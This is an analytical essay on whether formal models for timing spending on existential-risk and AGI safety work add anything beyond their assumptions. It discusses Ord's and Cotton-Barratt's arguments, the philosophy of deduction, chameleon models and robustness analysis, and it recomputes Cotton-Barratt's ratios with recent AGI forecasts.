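# Do formal timing models of existential-risk research mostly restate their assumptions?

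## What timing models are and what they are accused of

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who gives money or working time to reduce it has to decide when to give as well as what to support. A foundation can pay for research this year, or invest the money and pay for more research in ten years. A graduate can start working on the problem now, or first spend years gaining skills, influence and colleagues. A timing model is a set of equations for making that decision. The modeller starts from assumptions about money, people and danger, and calculates how much effort to put into safety in each period. Most such models deal with the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

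Critics object that the models' answers are only the modelers' guesses in mathematical form. Defenders reply that the mathematics helps modelers see which guesses matter and find mistakes that are easy to miss in prose.

In a simple timing model, a funder has a fixed sum, spends some share of it each year and earns a return on the rest. The yearly shares make up the spending schedule (for a research field, they are shares of its labour). The money can go to direct work, which tackles the safety problem itself, or to capacity-building, which increases the money, people or skill available later. Spending within any one year has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar adds less progress than the one before. Modellers often write progress as spending raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, $4 million spent in a single year buys two units of progress, while $1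 million in each of four years buys four, so the funder has a reason to spread the money out.

Timing models also include an AI timeline and a discount rate. The timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, and it determines how likely each year's work is to come too late. The discount rate makes a later success count for less by some percentage a year, here mostly because another catastrophe may come first. The modeller then looks for the schedule with the best average result across the possible arrival years.

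A model's inputs, or parameters, are the numbers the modeller has to supply, such as the growth rate of funding. Its structural assumptions are choices about the form of the equations, the actors or the goal. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a few inputs and equations that a reader can solve by hand. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, uses a model that has to be solved by computer.

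### The argument before the equations

The main considerations appeared in prose before they appeared in formal models. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to wait and four to start early.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it. Ord's example is a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had worked later, she would have known better what to work on.

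Ord set four effects against this: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Course setting, or correcting a field's direction, is more valuable the more work the field has left to do. Self-improvement, such as education and better organisation, is more valuable the earlier it comes, because there are more years in which to use it. Growth means spending labour now to have more of it later. Money in the stock market grows a few percent a year after inflation, so it buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others may grow a movement at double-digit rates, until it has reached everyone who was easy to persuade. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. Serial depth is the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper, so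 money that arrives late cannot make up for the lost years. He was least certain of this last effect, because the business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most.

Of the four, only serial depth is a reason to do direct work early. The others favour work on the field itself, so Ord advised giving more attention to its direction, skills and size over the following decade and doing most research on specific risks afterwards. He roughly estimated that specific research done at the time might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. His timetable came from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, and twelve of those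 years have now passed.

Ord allowed exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is credible or that wins academic respect for the subject. Readers made a broader case for early research. One argued that a movement needs real research to gather around, that doing the work teaches things theorising would not, and that a movement that waits may disband before it benefits from waiting. Another pointed out that if AGI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then early work makes up a larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt's models of the following year rest on much the same idea.

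*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts nearsightedness as a reason to concentrate on near-term risks now, because people see those risks more clearly. Its other reason is that nobody later can deal with them. (The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and much of this debate has taken place there.) Ord's premise therefore supports waiting if the question is when to work on a distant risk, but supports starting on near-term risks if the question is which risk to work on today. The two conclusions are compatible, but they are easy to confuse in conversation.

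In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts for the forum, drew readers' attention to Ord's essay again and asked whether there should have been more investment in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. The three people who explained their answers wrote about a shortage of talent, a possible partner organisation and the undue prominence of people with short AI timelines. None of them offered a calculation, although Ord had ended his essay by suggesting that quantitative models might bring some big gains.

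### Three complaints

The charge that these models restate their assumptions covers at least three objections, which need different replies.

The broadest accusation applies to all deduction. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain more than its premises, and a model is a long valid argument, so its results can only be what the modeller's assumptions already imply. This is equally true of every theorem, so it is an odd complaint to make about timing models in particular. How much it matters depends on whether anyone could have seen the conclusion without deriving it.

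A narrower complaint is that, although calculation can be useful, one or two guessed numbers decide the result in this subject. Suppose that recruitment grows a movement by 10% a year. The movement becomes about eleven times as large over 25 years, the near end of Ord's range, but grows by only about 60% over five. Someone who expects AGI in five years and someone who expects it in 25 will therefore disagree about capacity-building, and if each enters their own timeline into the same model, each may simply get their existing opinion back in a more precise form. In the forum post *How to think about an uncertain future*, weeatquince (2020) worried that calculations of this kind can give a false impression of precision, and that decision makers may then invest too heavily in an option whose case is highly uncertain. He told a critic that he objected only to the overuse of one type of quantitative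 model, not to such models in general. However, the recruitment arithmetic needs no timing model, and Ord's prose advice depends just as heavily on the arrival date.

The remaining complaint is that the form of the equations may fix the answer. A model with no term for nearsightedness cannot favour waiting to learn more, whatever numbers are entered. The forum's sharpest statement of this objection is about a neighbouring kind of model, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), in which people become willing to spend more on safety as they grow richer. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, trading consumption against danger, and that this "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that the same framework, applied to nuclear war, predicts no spending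 and no arsenals. Real governments arm because they fear each other, and even the largest state is only a small part of the world that a catastrophe would harm. The model leaves out this rivalry, so changing its inputs cannot account for it.

Buck Shlegeris, later chief technology officer of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quoted Shulman with approval in November 2020, more than a year after the paper was posted. He thought other commenters were treating it as strong evidence. He was glad someone had worked through the details, but considered it a simple model "which we probably shouldn't use to influence our beliefs very much".

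His verdict does not automatically apply to timing models. Someone modelling a single funder's budget can take the world's rivalry and neglect as given and ask how that funder should respond to them. But the modeller then has to assume something about how other funders and AI developers will behave, and a critic can raise the structural complaint again about that assumption.

### What the defenders claim

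One testable claim in defence of timing models is that they help people find cruxes, the disputed assumptions that would change the conclusion if they were changed. When Aschenbrenner's post won a forum prize in May 2020, Aaron Gertler wrote in the announcement that he would expect an economist who disagreed to be able to "pin down where his argument goes awry". Something like that did happen. Shulman could name the exact assumption he rejected, and another reader, kbog, had picked out the same one in August 2020, worrying that competition between states might really change things. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney used the method on an objection instead of a proposal. He made one version of the challenge precise with two simple models and looked at the results for various plausible combinations of inputs.

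Another claim is that models expose inconsistencies and gaps. Ord, for example, wrote that growth work now might produce "ten times as much value", without stating the baseline. Suppose his other figure is exactly a tenth, so that direct research now is worth a tenth of direct research later. If the baseline is direct research later, growth work now beats direct research now by a hundred to one. If the baseline is direct research now, growth work wins by only ten to one and ties with waiting and doing the research later. The difference matters to a funder who could hold on to the money. Writing the comparison as an equation requires choosing a baseline, which a reader of Ord's sentence might not notice is missing.

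A similar confusion arose over Aschenbrenner's paper, which uses a hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Two readers discussed whether a halt to economic growth might lower this rate from around 20% to around 1%. The first figure came from a later estimate by Ord of the risk from human causes over the next hundred years. Philip Trammell, who had supervised the paper, replied that Ord's figure was a total for the century, with most of the risk coming from future developments. If the rate today were, say, 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%.

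The last claim is that models check intuitions about compound growth. Ord's figure of a hundred hours from one is a fair one to test. If compounding alone had to supply that gain, a movement growing at 10% a year would need 48 years, well past the end of his timetable. At 20% a year it would need 25 years with no plateau, although Ord expected one. He may also have had quick one-off gains from recruitment in mind, and this calculation shows how much those gains would have to contribute.

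### Tests for a model

A timing model deserves attention only if it produces an answer that the verbal argument did not already contain, the answer holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, and someone should have acted differently because of it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version of the novelty test in the discussion under Zhang (2021), *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*. He was far more suspicious of quantitative models of the long-run future than Linchuan Zhang was. Shah wrote that he could change his mind if someone modelled a popular question about the long-run future and reached a conclusion that people did not already know from verbal arguments. The important inputs could not be personal guesses, and he should not be able to pick the model apart immediately. The question also had to be one without existing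 models, so he excluded patient philanthropy, which means investing now to give later. Timing models therefore fell outside his challenge, though others can still apply his remaining conditions to them.

Another participant thought that requiring a new conclusion was too demanding, and proposed that a model with well-grounded inputs should count if it substantially changed the beliefs of people who know the subject. Shah accepted this. Zhang himself replied that a weak model only has to do better than whatever people would otherwise rely on. Medicine is harder to experiment in than physics, he said, but clinical intuition is still not a better guide to a drug's effects than a randomised trial.

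Novelty is also hard to judge with hindsight. In 2020 Shah defended a report by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, on whether economic growth might become explosive this century. The report's conclusion matched what he and others already believed. But Shah argued that it could plausibly have found that no such growth was coming, in which case AI would have looked less urgent and the funder would presumably have moved money elsewhere. Weeatquince was unpersuaded, and said he would have expected little from such long-range work before seeing any result. They disagreed about how open the answer was beforehand, and the same question arises for a timing model whose author likes the result.

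Modellers test a result with sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and see how much the answer changes. If the recommendation flips within the range of values that informed people defend, the input responsible is a crux. If the recommendation holds across that range, the complaint that the inputs are guesses becomes much weaker. Sensitivity analysis can't answer Shulman's kind of objection, because every run uses the same equations. Answering it takes a second model with a different structure.

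Asking whether anyone acted differently tests whether a model was used, and a sound model can fail that test because nobody read it. Influence is also hard to trace. Zhang described two ways of dealing with a model that contradicts one's judgement. One is to adjust the judgement in light of the model, then decide by judgement. The other is to correct the model in light of the judgement, then decide by the model. He thought people in effective altruism usually did the first and had not given the second a fair trial. Either way, the final decision may look quite different from the model's first output, so a funder who departs from a published schedule may still have learned from it.

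## What a calculation can add to its own premises

People plainly learn things from valid arguments, even though the premises already contain the conclusion. A timing model is a long valid argument, so it is fair to ask what anyone learns by working out its answer. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the general problem as a paradox of inference: if an argument's conclusion goes beyond its premises, the argument is invalid, and if it doesn't, the argument seems useless.

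Duží (2010), in *The Paradox of Inference and the Non-Triviality of Analytic Information*, connects the paradox with the theory of information that Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed in the early 1950s. They measured a statement's content by how much it rules out, as one minus its probability. If "it will rain" has a probability of 0.3, its content is 0.7, while "it will rain or it will not" has a probability of 1 and a content of zero. An argument is valid exactly when the statement "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" is true in every possible case. That statement also has a probability of 1, so by this measure a proof adds no information to its premises. The philosopher Carl Hempel had already accepted this conclusion in 1945, allowing only that a theorem can be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed what the axioms implied (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009,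 *The enduring scandal of deduction*).

The logician Jaakko Hintikka thought it a scandal to say that deduction adds no information, since any clever freshman could ask what mathematics would then be for. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka explains that some possibilities only appear to be open, and it takes inference to rule them out. Surface information is what a statement conveys while those possibilities still count as open, and depth information is what it conveys once they are ruled out. Deduction increases surface information but leaves depth information unchanged. For example, a funder who has settled on a growth rate, a timeline and a rate of diminishing returns may think that either saving or spending would still be reasonable. If a calculation rules out saving, she learns nothing new about AI, but she does learn that her own beliefs already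 excluded an option she had been treating as open.

Hintikka's measure covers only part of logic. For statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", he counted surface and depth information as equal, because a mechanical procedure can settle every question about them. One can write a Sudoku puzzle entirely in such statements, and the printed digits fix every empty square, so on his account nobody learns anything by solving it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the procedure may be too slow to be of any use. It lists every combination of true and false, and the list doubles with each extra statement, from about a thousand lines for ten statements to more than a million trillion trillion for a hundred. Computer scientists think it very likely that no other method is fast in every case, though nobody has proved it. Hintikka's measure therefore credits people with information they could never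 extract, which makes it a poor measure of what they know.

The philosophers D’Agostino and Floridi propose grading deductions by how much supposing they require. In an easy Sudoku, each step follows from the digits on the page. In a hard one, the solver may have to suppose that a square holds a 7, follow the consequences, and withdraw the 7 if they contradict each other. D’Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition virtual information, because the premises do not contain it but the reasoner needs it to reach the conclusion. The more suppositions the reasoner has to nest, the deeper the deduction. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes deduction, understood this way, as "informative, albeit non-empirical".

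So timing models restate their assumptions in the same sense that Pythagoras's theorem restates the axioms of geometry. A criticism of timing models in particular needs a further argument. A critic can argue that the deduction is shallow, so that anyone who had read the assumptions could have seen the answer. One exception in the field is the philosopher David Thorstad's derivation that a high level of existential risk can lower the value of reducing it. A critic can also argue that the premises do not deserve belief, since even a model that is hard to solve can give bad advice if its assumed arrival date is wrong.

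### Dimes and pennies

In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling published a surprising deduction that can be carried out with paper and coins. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) describes it step by step. Dimes and pennies, which stand for two groups of people, are scattered over an eight-by-eight grid, at most one to a square, with some squares left empty. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are of its own kind. Each discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and the moves continue until every coin is content.

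In Schelling's model, dimes and pennies on a board tend strongly to sort into separate blocks, even though the rule for moving looks tolerant. A coin with six neighbours stays where it is when four of them are of the other kind. But each dime that moves leaves the dimes near it with one fewer neighbour of their own kind, so some of them move too. Sugden ran the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

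In Schelling's checkerboard model, mild preferences can produce sharp segregation without any deliberate policy or strong wish to live apart. Schelling remarked that simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit propositions that begin with "It stands to reason that". Nobody lives on a checkerboard, but one imaginable city where this happens is enough to refute the claim that mild preferences could never produce sharp segregation.

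Sugden thinks that Schelling also hoped to persuade readers that mild preferences help to cause segregation in real American cities. Deduction can't establish that. The exercise shows what preferences do when everything else is as it is on the checkerboard, with square plots, two colours and identical tastes. Schelling would have a theorem about checkerboards if he included all those conditions in his claim, but if he dropped them he would be generalising from one case to others, like someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Detroit and expects it in Cleveland. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's.

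He himself thinks we can put more trust in conclusions about the world drawn from a model when the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about causes. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but whose characters behave as people do. When a model's assumptions do not fit together, he suspects that the modeller chose them to reach a predetermined result.

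A timing model also proves a theorem about an imaginary case, in which a funder with a given fortune, returns curve and timeline does best by spending a certain amount each year. A real funder who follows the advice takes the same inductive step, with less evidence than Schelling's readers had. They could see the pattern he meant to explain in real cities, but she has no past worlds that built AGI in which to check which funders timed their spending well. Her reason to follow the advice therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model's assumptions are credible.

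### Cases and counterexamples

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) argues that economists often treat a model as one more case to reason from, alongside experiments and historical episodes, rather than as a general rule. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In a model where both care only about money, the first player offers almost nothing and the second accepts, but experiments often come out differently. Those results would refute the model if it were a general rule. An economist who treats it as a case can still use it when advising on a real negotiation, by asking whether the situation is more like the model or the experiments.

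On this view, an imagined case is new to the extent that nobody had thought of it before. George Akerlof proved in 1970 that a market in used cars can collapse completely when only the sellers know which cars are bad. Gilboa and colleagues call the proof rather obvious in hindsight, but say that economists tend to think it changed how they see markets. A timing result might likewise be worth deriving even if it looks obvious afterwards.

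A funder could use timing models in this way, setting them beside the record of foundations that spent quickly or slowly. But the judgement of similarity is not part of the model, and two readers may judge differently. The guesswork then moves from the inputs to the comparison, where it is harder to inspect. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) concede in a later paper, *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, that much of this literature, including their own work, can look "somewhat apologetic".

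The later paper also describes testing a single argument, a more modest use that is easier to defend. Suppose someone proposes to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket straight at it and flying for three days. A flat drawing of the Moon as a dot moving round a circle is enough to show the mistake. The Moon travels about a kilometre a second, so it will have moved some 260,000 kilometres by the time the rocket arrives. The drawing leaves out gravity and the third dimension, so it is no use for navigation, but the proposer can't save his plan just by calling the drawing unrealistic. He has to say which of the missing things would make the plan work.

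A crude timing model can also show that an argument is missing a premise. One such argument is that a funder who thinks AGI may well arrive within a year should spend everything now. Suppose she has $4 million to spend over two years, and each year's progress is the square root of that year's spending in millions. There is an even chance that AGI arrives before the second year and makes any leftover money useless. Spending everything now yields 2 units of progress, while the best split, $3.2 million now and $0.8 million in the second year, yields about 2.24 on average. A short timeline is therefore not enough to justify spending everything now. The argument needs another premise, for instance that returns hardly diminish at all.

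Finding that missing premise is useful even if nobody believes the figure of $3.2 million, because the funder now knows that she should find out how fast returns diminish. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, gives sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, with explanation and guiding data collection near the top (the blog post *What use are models?* reproduces the list). Epstein also points out that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic will unfold is already running a model, one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. That is a good reason to write the model down, but a weaker reason to trust its output, because a modeller can only include what she knows how to put into equations, and an experienced grant-maker may be taking account of things the modeller doesn't know how to formalise.

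### Chameleons

Suppose, though, that people do start quoting the $3.2 million figure. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) is about models that rest on doubtful assumptions but whose conclusions people apply to the real economy without enough scrutiny. An earlier version, published in Spanish as *Camaleones* (2014), explains how this happens. A reasonably skilled theorist can find assumptions that yield almost any result she wants, much as a careless researcher can pick the data that suit him. Pfleiderer calls this theoretical cherry-picking and notes that modellers may do it unintentionally.

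Pfleiderer accepts working backwards from a result to see what it requires. He also accepts what he calls bookshelf models, which only explore what follows from a set of assumptions. He objects when someone uses such a model to recommend a policy and then, when a sceptic questions the assumptions, replies that it was only a theoretical exercise. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) highlights his remark that "Q shows that X" should be short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but that some readers forget the assumptions and begin to treat X as a plausible statement about the world.

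In the two-year example, the best plan still keeps back about $400 even if the chance that AGI arrives before the second year is raised to 99%. This is because the example assumes that progress is spending raised to a power between 0 and 1. The first dollar spent in any year is then enormously productive, so the funder always keeps something for later if there is any chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. The example could easily be misused to claim that "models show funders should always hold a reserve", when that result comes from the square root it assumes, not from anything about AI.

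Pfleiderer proposes filtering models before using them, by asking whether their assumptions fit what we already know and whether they leave out anything important. *Chameleon models in economics* replies that economists should test such models rigorously against data wherever they can, and should not reject them in advance. Pfleiderer had already argued that this overrates how well data can tell economic models apart. For timing models he seems clearly right, because AGI will arrive at most once and no funder can rerun the years before it. (Economists who estimate the damage from extreme global warming have a similar problem.) Researchers can test some of the inputs separately, but they can't test the recommended schedule, so they have to do much of the filtering by argument.

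### Agreement between false models

If modellers can't test a result directly, they can check whether it still holds when they change the equations. The biologist Richard Levins gave this practice its slogan in 1966: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend a careful version of it in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller cares about, from its tractability assumptions, which are false or meaningless but make the equations solvable. If a result still holds when modellers swap one tractability assumption for another, it probably doesn't depend on either.

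Their example comes from the economics of cities. Firms cluster when, among other things, transport is cheap. Some modellers assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that a fraction of the goods melts on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but clustering appears under either one, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to bias the result in the same direction.

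The two-year example makes a substantial assumption, diminishing returns, and uses the square root to represent it for convenience. If we replace the square root with another curve that flattens out, the logarithm of one plus the spending in millions, the funder should still keep back a substantial sum at even odds, now $1 million instead of $0.8 million. At 99%, she should spend everything instead of keeping back $400.

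Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated what robustness analysis can achieve. Swapping a few assumptions leaves many other false ones in place, and all versions of the model share them. The replacements also tend to come from the same set of modelling tools, so agreement between versions is hardly independent evidence. They therefore think robustness analysis can help discover hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Odenbaugh adds in *Robustness Redux* that if the replacement assumption is true, the modeller could have used it from the start, and if it is another idealisation, the original worry returns.

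The objection applies to the two curves because both make each dollar spent in a year less productive than the one before. Suppose instead that the only worthwhile project is a laboratory that costs the whole $4 million and is useless half-built. Then the funder should spend everything at once, whatever the odds. We could not have inferred this from the agreement between the square root and the logarithm.

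Kuorikoski and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that robustness is no substitute for data, and that it means little unless the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. They reject the demand that modellers replace every false assumption, since only reality itself would meet it. On the toolbox, they answer that results become more trustworthy when other people, with different training, try to refute them. Sugden also objects that robustness arguments apply only within models. They can show that what happens on a checkerboard also happens on a grid of hexagons, but someone still has to make the inference from those models to a real city such as Cleveland.

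Agreement among timing models is weak evidence for the assumptions they share, such as a funder who maximises an average over arrival dates. Disagreement is more informative because it can show which assumption a result depends on. According to a well-known theorem, different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue, but this fails once one bidder's valuation can depend on what another knows. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova cite this case against robustness analysis. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to find the assumption on which the theorem depends. Similarly, if advice to save no longer held when a modeller added a second funder, funders would learn that the advice depends on there being only one, and they could use that finding without believing either model.

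## Small models that can be worked by hand

Suppose a safety researcher can spend the next year on one of two projects. One would help only if AGI arrives within 20 years, the other only if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now, and she thinks the later period is several times as likely. Cotton-Barratt built two models of this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He left out arrival times beyond 70 years because today's work would probably matter less then. He called the 20-year dividing line "somewhat arbitrary" and put it roughly where he thought the best strategies might start to differ.

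Two considerations favour the early scenario even though it is less likely. One is nearsightedness, since people see nearby threats more clearly. The other is diminishing returns, since the early problem will receive less work in total. An argument in prose can establish the direction of each effect, but not whether together they outweigh the difference in likelihood.

### Direct work

The first model assumes that extra work on either problem doesn't change how much work anyone else does. The value of a little extra work is then the chance of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. To estimate the latter, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success is roughly linear in the logarithm of total resources spent.

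He had explained why in an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, its difficulty might be about equally likely to fall within any factor of ten across a wide range. Suppose making AGI safe could take anything from one researcher-year to a million. That range covers six factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in work adds a sixth to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 takes 90 more, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more for the same gain. On average, a researcher-year in the first range adds a hundred times as much to the chance of success as one in the second. More generally, if x units of work have been done, the effect of one more is proportional to 1/x.

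The rule has exceptions. If solving a problem requires a long routine task that is certain to take 1,000 units of work, the first 999 units can't solve it, and returns around 1,000 units are far from logarithmic.

Dividing the value of early-scenario work by the value of later-scenario work gives a product of three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of later work = p × n × r

Here p is the chance that AGI comes early divided by the chance that it comes later. The relevance ratio, n, compares how useful today's work is for each scenario, allowing for nearsightedness. The resource ratio, r, is the total work the later problem will eventually receive divided by the total for the early one. The later problem's total is the numerator because an extra unit of work achieves less on a problem that receives more in total.

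Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The eight estimates of p, given after a discussion, ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, with a median of 0.22. The five estimates of n, given without discussion, were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The five estimates of r were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. With the medians, the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, although a p of 0.22 gives that scenario only an 18% chance.

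He added a caution about estimating r. The formula uses the average of 1/x, where x is the amount of work a problem will receive, not 1 divided by the average of x. Suppose the early problem will receive 1 unit of work, and the later one is equally likely to receive 2 units or 18. The later problem will receive 10 units on average, so an estimator might reasonably put the ratio at 10. But the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is 1/3.6, so the correct ratio is 3.6, and the model's answer falls from 3.3 to about 1.2. Someone comparing the scenarios in conversation would have no reason to notice the difference.

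### Work that attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption that work today has no influence on later work was particularly questionable. His second model goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the attention and effort the problem has already received. Raising the total work done so far on a problem by 1% therefore keeps that total 1% higher from then on.

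If a field has done 100 researcher-years of work, one more is an extra 1%. A field that would have reached 1,000 researcher-years when AGI arrives now reaches 1,010, and one that would have reached 100,000 now reaches 101,000. Under the logarithmic rule, both increases add the same amount to the chance of success. The arrival date therefore drops out of the calculation, except through p, and so does the amount of work still to come. What remains is the work already done, because an extra year is a bigger proportional boost to a smaller field:

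value of early work ÷ value of later work = p × h

The ratio h is the work done so far on the later problem divided by the work done on the early one. The five estimates were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10, again without discussion. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He thought the assumption that a field grows exponentially until AGI arrives was unrealistic, and noted that it favours the later problem. He also treated the two fields as independent, though work on one probably helps the other grow, and he wasn't sure which way that biases the answer. The full versions of the models have extra terms that he expected to be close to 1. One compares how widely the difficulty of each problem might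 range. Even if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, that term can't exceed 2.

He concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly support more attention to early AGI. He also concluded that work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting more work. Dividing the first model's answer by the second's cancels the probability ratio and leaves 1.5 × 10 ÷ 3 = 5. Growing the field, compared with doing direct work, is therefore five times as attractive for the later problem as for the early one, whatever someone believes about when AGI will come. This result is more useful than either model's answer alone, though it still depends on guesses about the other three ratios.

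Because explicit models can be brittle, he also asked, without using one, which scenario people would neglect if nobody corrected them. People like threats to be close and concrete, which might draw them to the early-AGI scenario. But they also hate looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted those years. He thought the second effect was probably stronger, which matched his tentative reading of the models.

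### How much the guesses matter

Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The following calculations, which he did not publish, use only his formulas and the estimates he collected.

Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, for the first model. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153. The answer can vary more than a thousandfold, from strongly favouring later work to overwhelmingly favouring early work. The second model's answer ranges from 0.17 to 17. Someone who thinks these models only restate their authors' guesses could cite these ranges as evidence.

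However, the extremes combine the most lopsided answers to every question, and probably nobody held all of those views. With p at its median, 19 of the 25 possible pairs of estimates for n and r favour early work. Changing a single input in the first model reverses the answer only if r takes its lowest value, 1.4. The second model is less stable, since two of the five estimates of h reverse its answer.

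With the other inputs at their medians, the first model favours early work whenever p is above 1/15, and the second does so whenever p is above 1/3. The choice of model therefore matters only between those two values. For someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within 70 years, these thresholds correspond to about a 6% and a 25% chance that it arrives in the first 20. Both models favour later work below the lower threshold and early work above the higher one. The institute's median, equivalent to 18%, fell between them, where the models disagree.

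These thresholds depend on the logarithmic rule, which Cotton-Barratt admitted "was doing quite a bit of work". If success instead rises with the square root of total resources, returns diminish more slowly. A tenfold difference in resources makes early work only about 3.2 times as productive, and the first model's answer drops from 3.3 to 1.04, almost a tie. The second model's answer drops from 0.66 to 0.21, because a 1% boost is now worth more to a field that will be larger when AGI arrives. Under the square root rule, the models' conclusions differ for any p between about 0.21 and 1.05. The shape of the returns curve therefore matters as much here as most of the estimators' numbers.

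### The same formulas with newer forecasts

People's AI timelines have shortened since 2015. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Drawing straight lines between those dates puts about 41% of the probability before 2046 and 56% in the following 50 years, so p is about 0.73.

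That is well above 1/3, so early work now comes out ahead in both models, by about 11 to 1 and 2.2 to 1. In the survey, a system counted as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI would presumably reach Cotton-Barratt's "roughly human-level" sooner, and an earlier date would raise p further.

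Four years earlier, the answer depended on whose forecasts were used. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reports results from a 2022 tournament in which people forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. By the same straight-line method, their p was about 0.24, so the two models would still have disagreed. The experts' p was about 0.57.

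The most aggressive recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even if we take the 35% and put all the remaining probability after 2046, p is 0.54.

| Forecast | p | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 (Cotton-Barratt) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
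| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.71 |
| Experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.57 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.73 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Lowest case, 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | 0.54 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

Values above 1 favour work on the early scenario. All the rows use the 2015 medians for n, r and h.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects the last of these forecasts. Tadepalli argues that the evidence behind it concerns the automation of AI research, and doesn't show that automated research would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything. This dispute hardly affects the choice between Cotton-Barratt's two scenarios. Someone can think AGI in 2027 very unlikely and still give it more than a 25% chance by 2046, and above that level both models lead to the same choice.

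The agreement is less secure than it looks in the table, because the other inputs are eleven years old. If safety researchers have by now done as much work on early AGI as on later AGI, then h is 1, and the second model gives 0.73 with the 2026 expert forecast, which again favours later work, but only slightly. The disagreement, which used to depend on timelines, would then depend on how to classify the field's past work, which someone could at least try to count.

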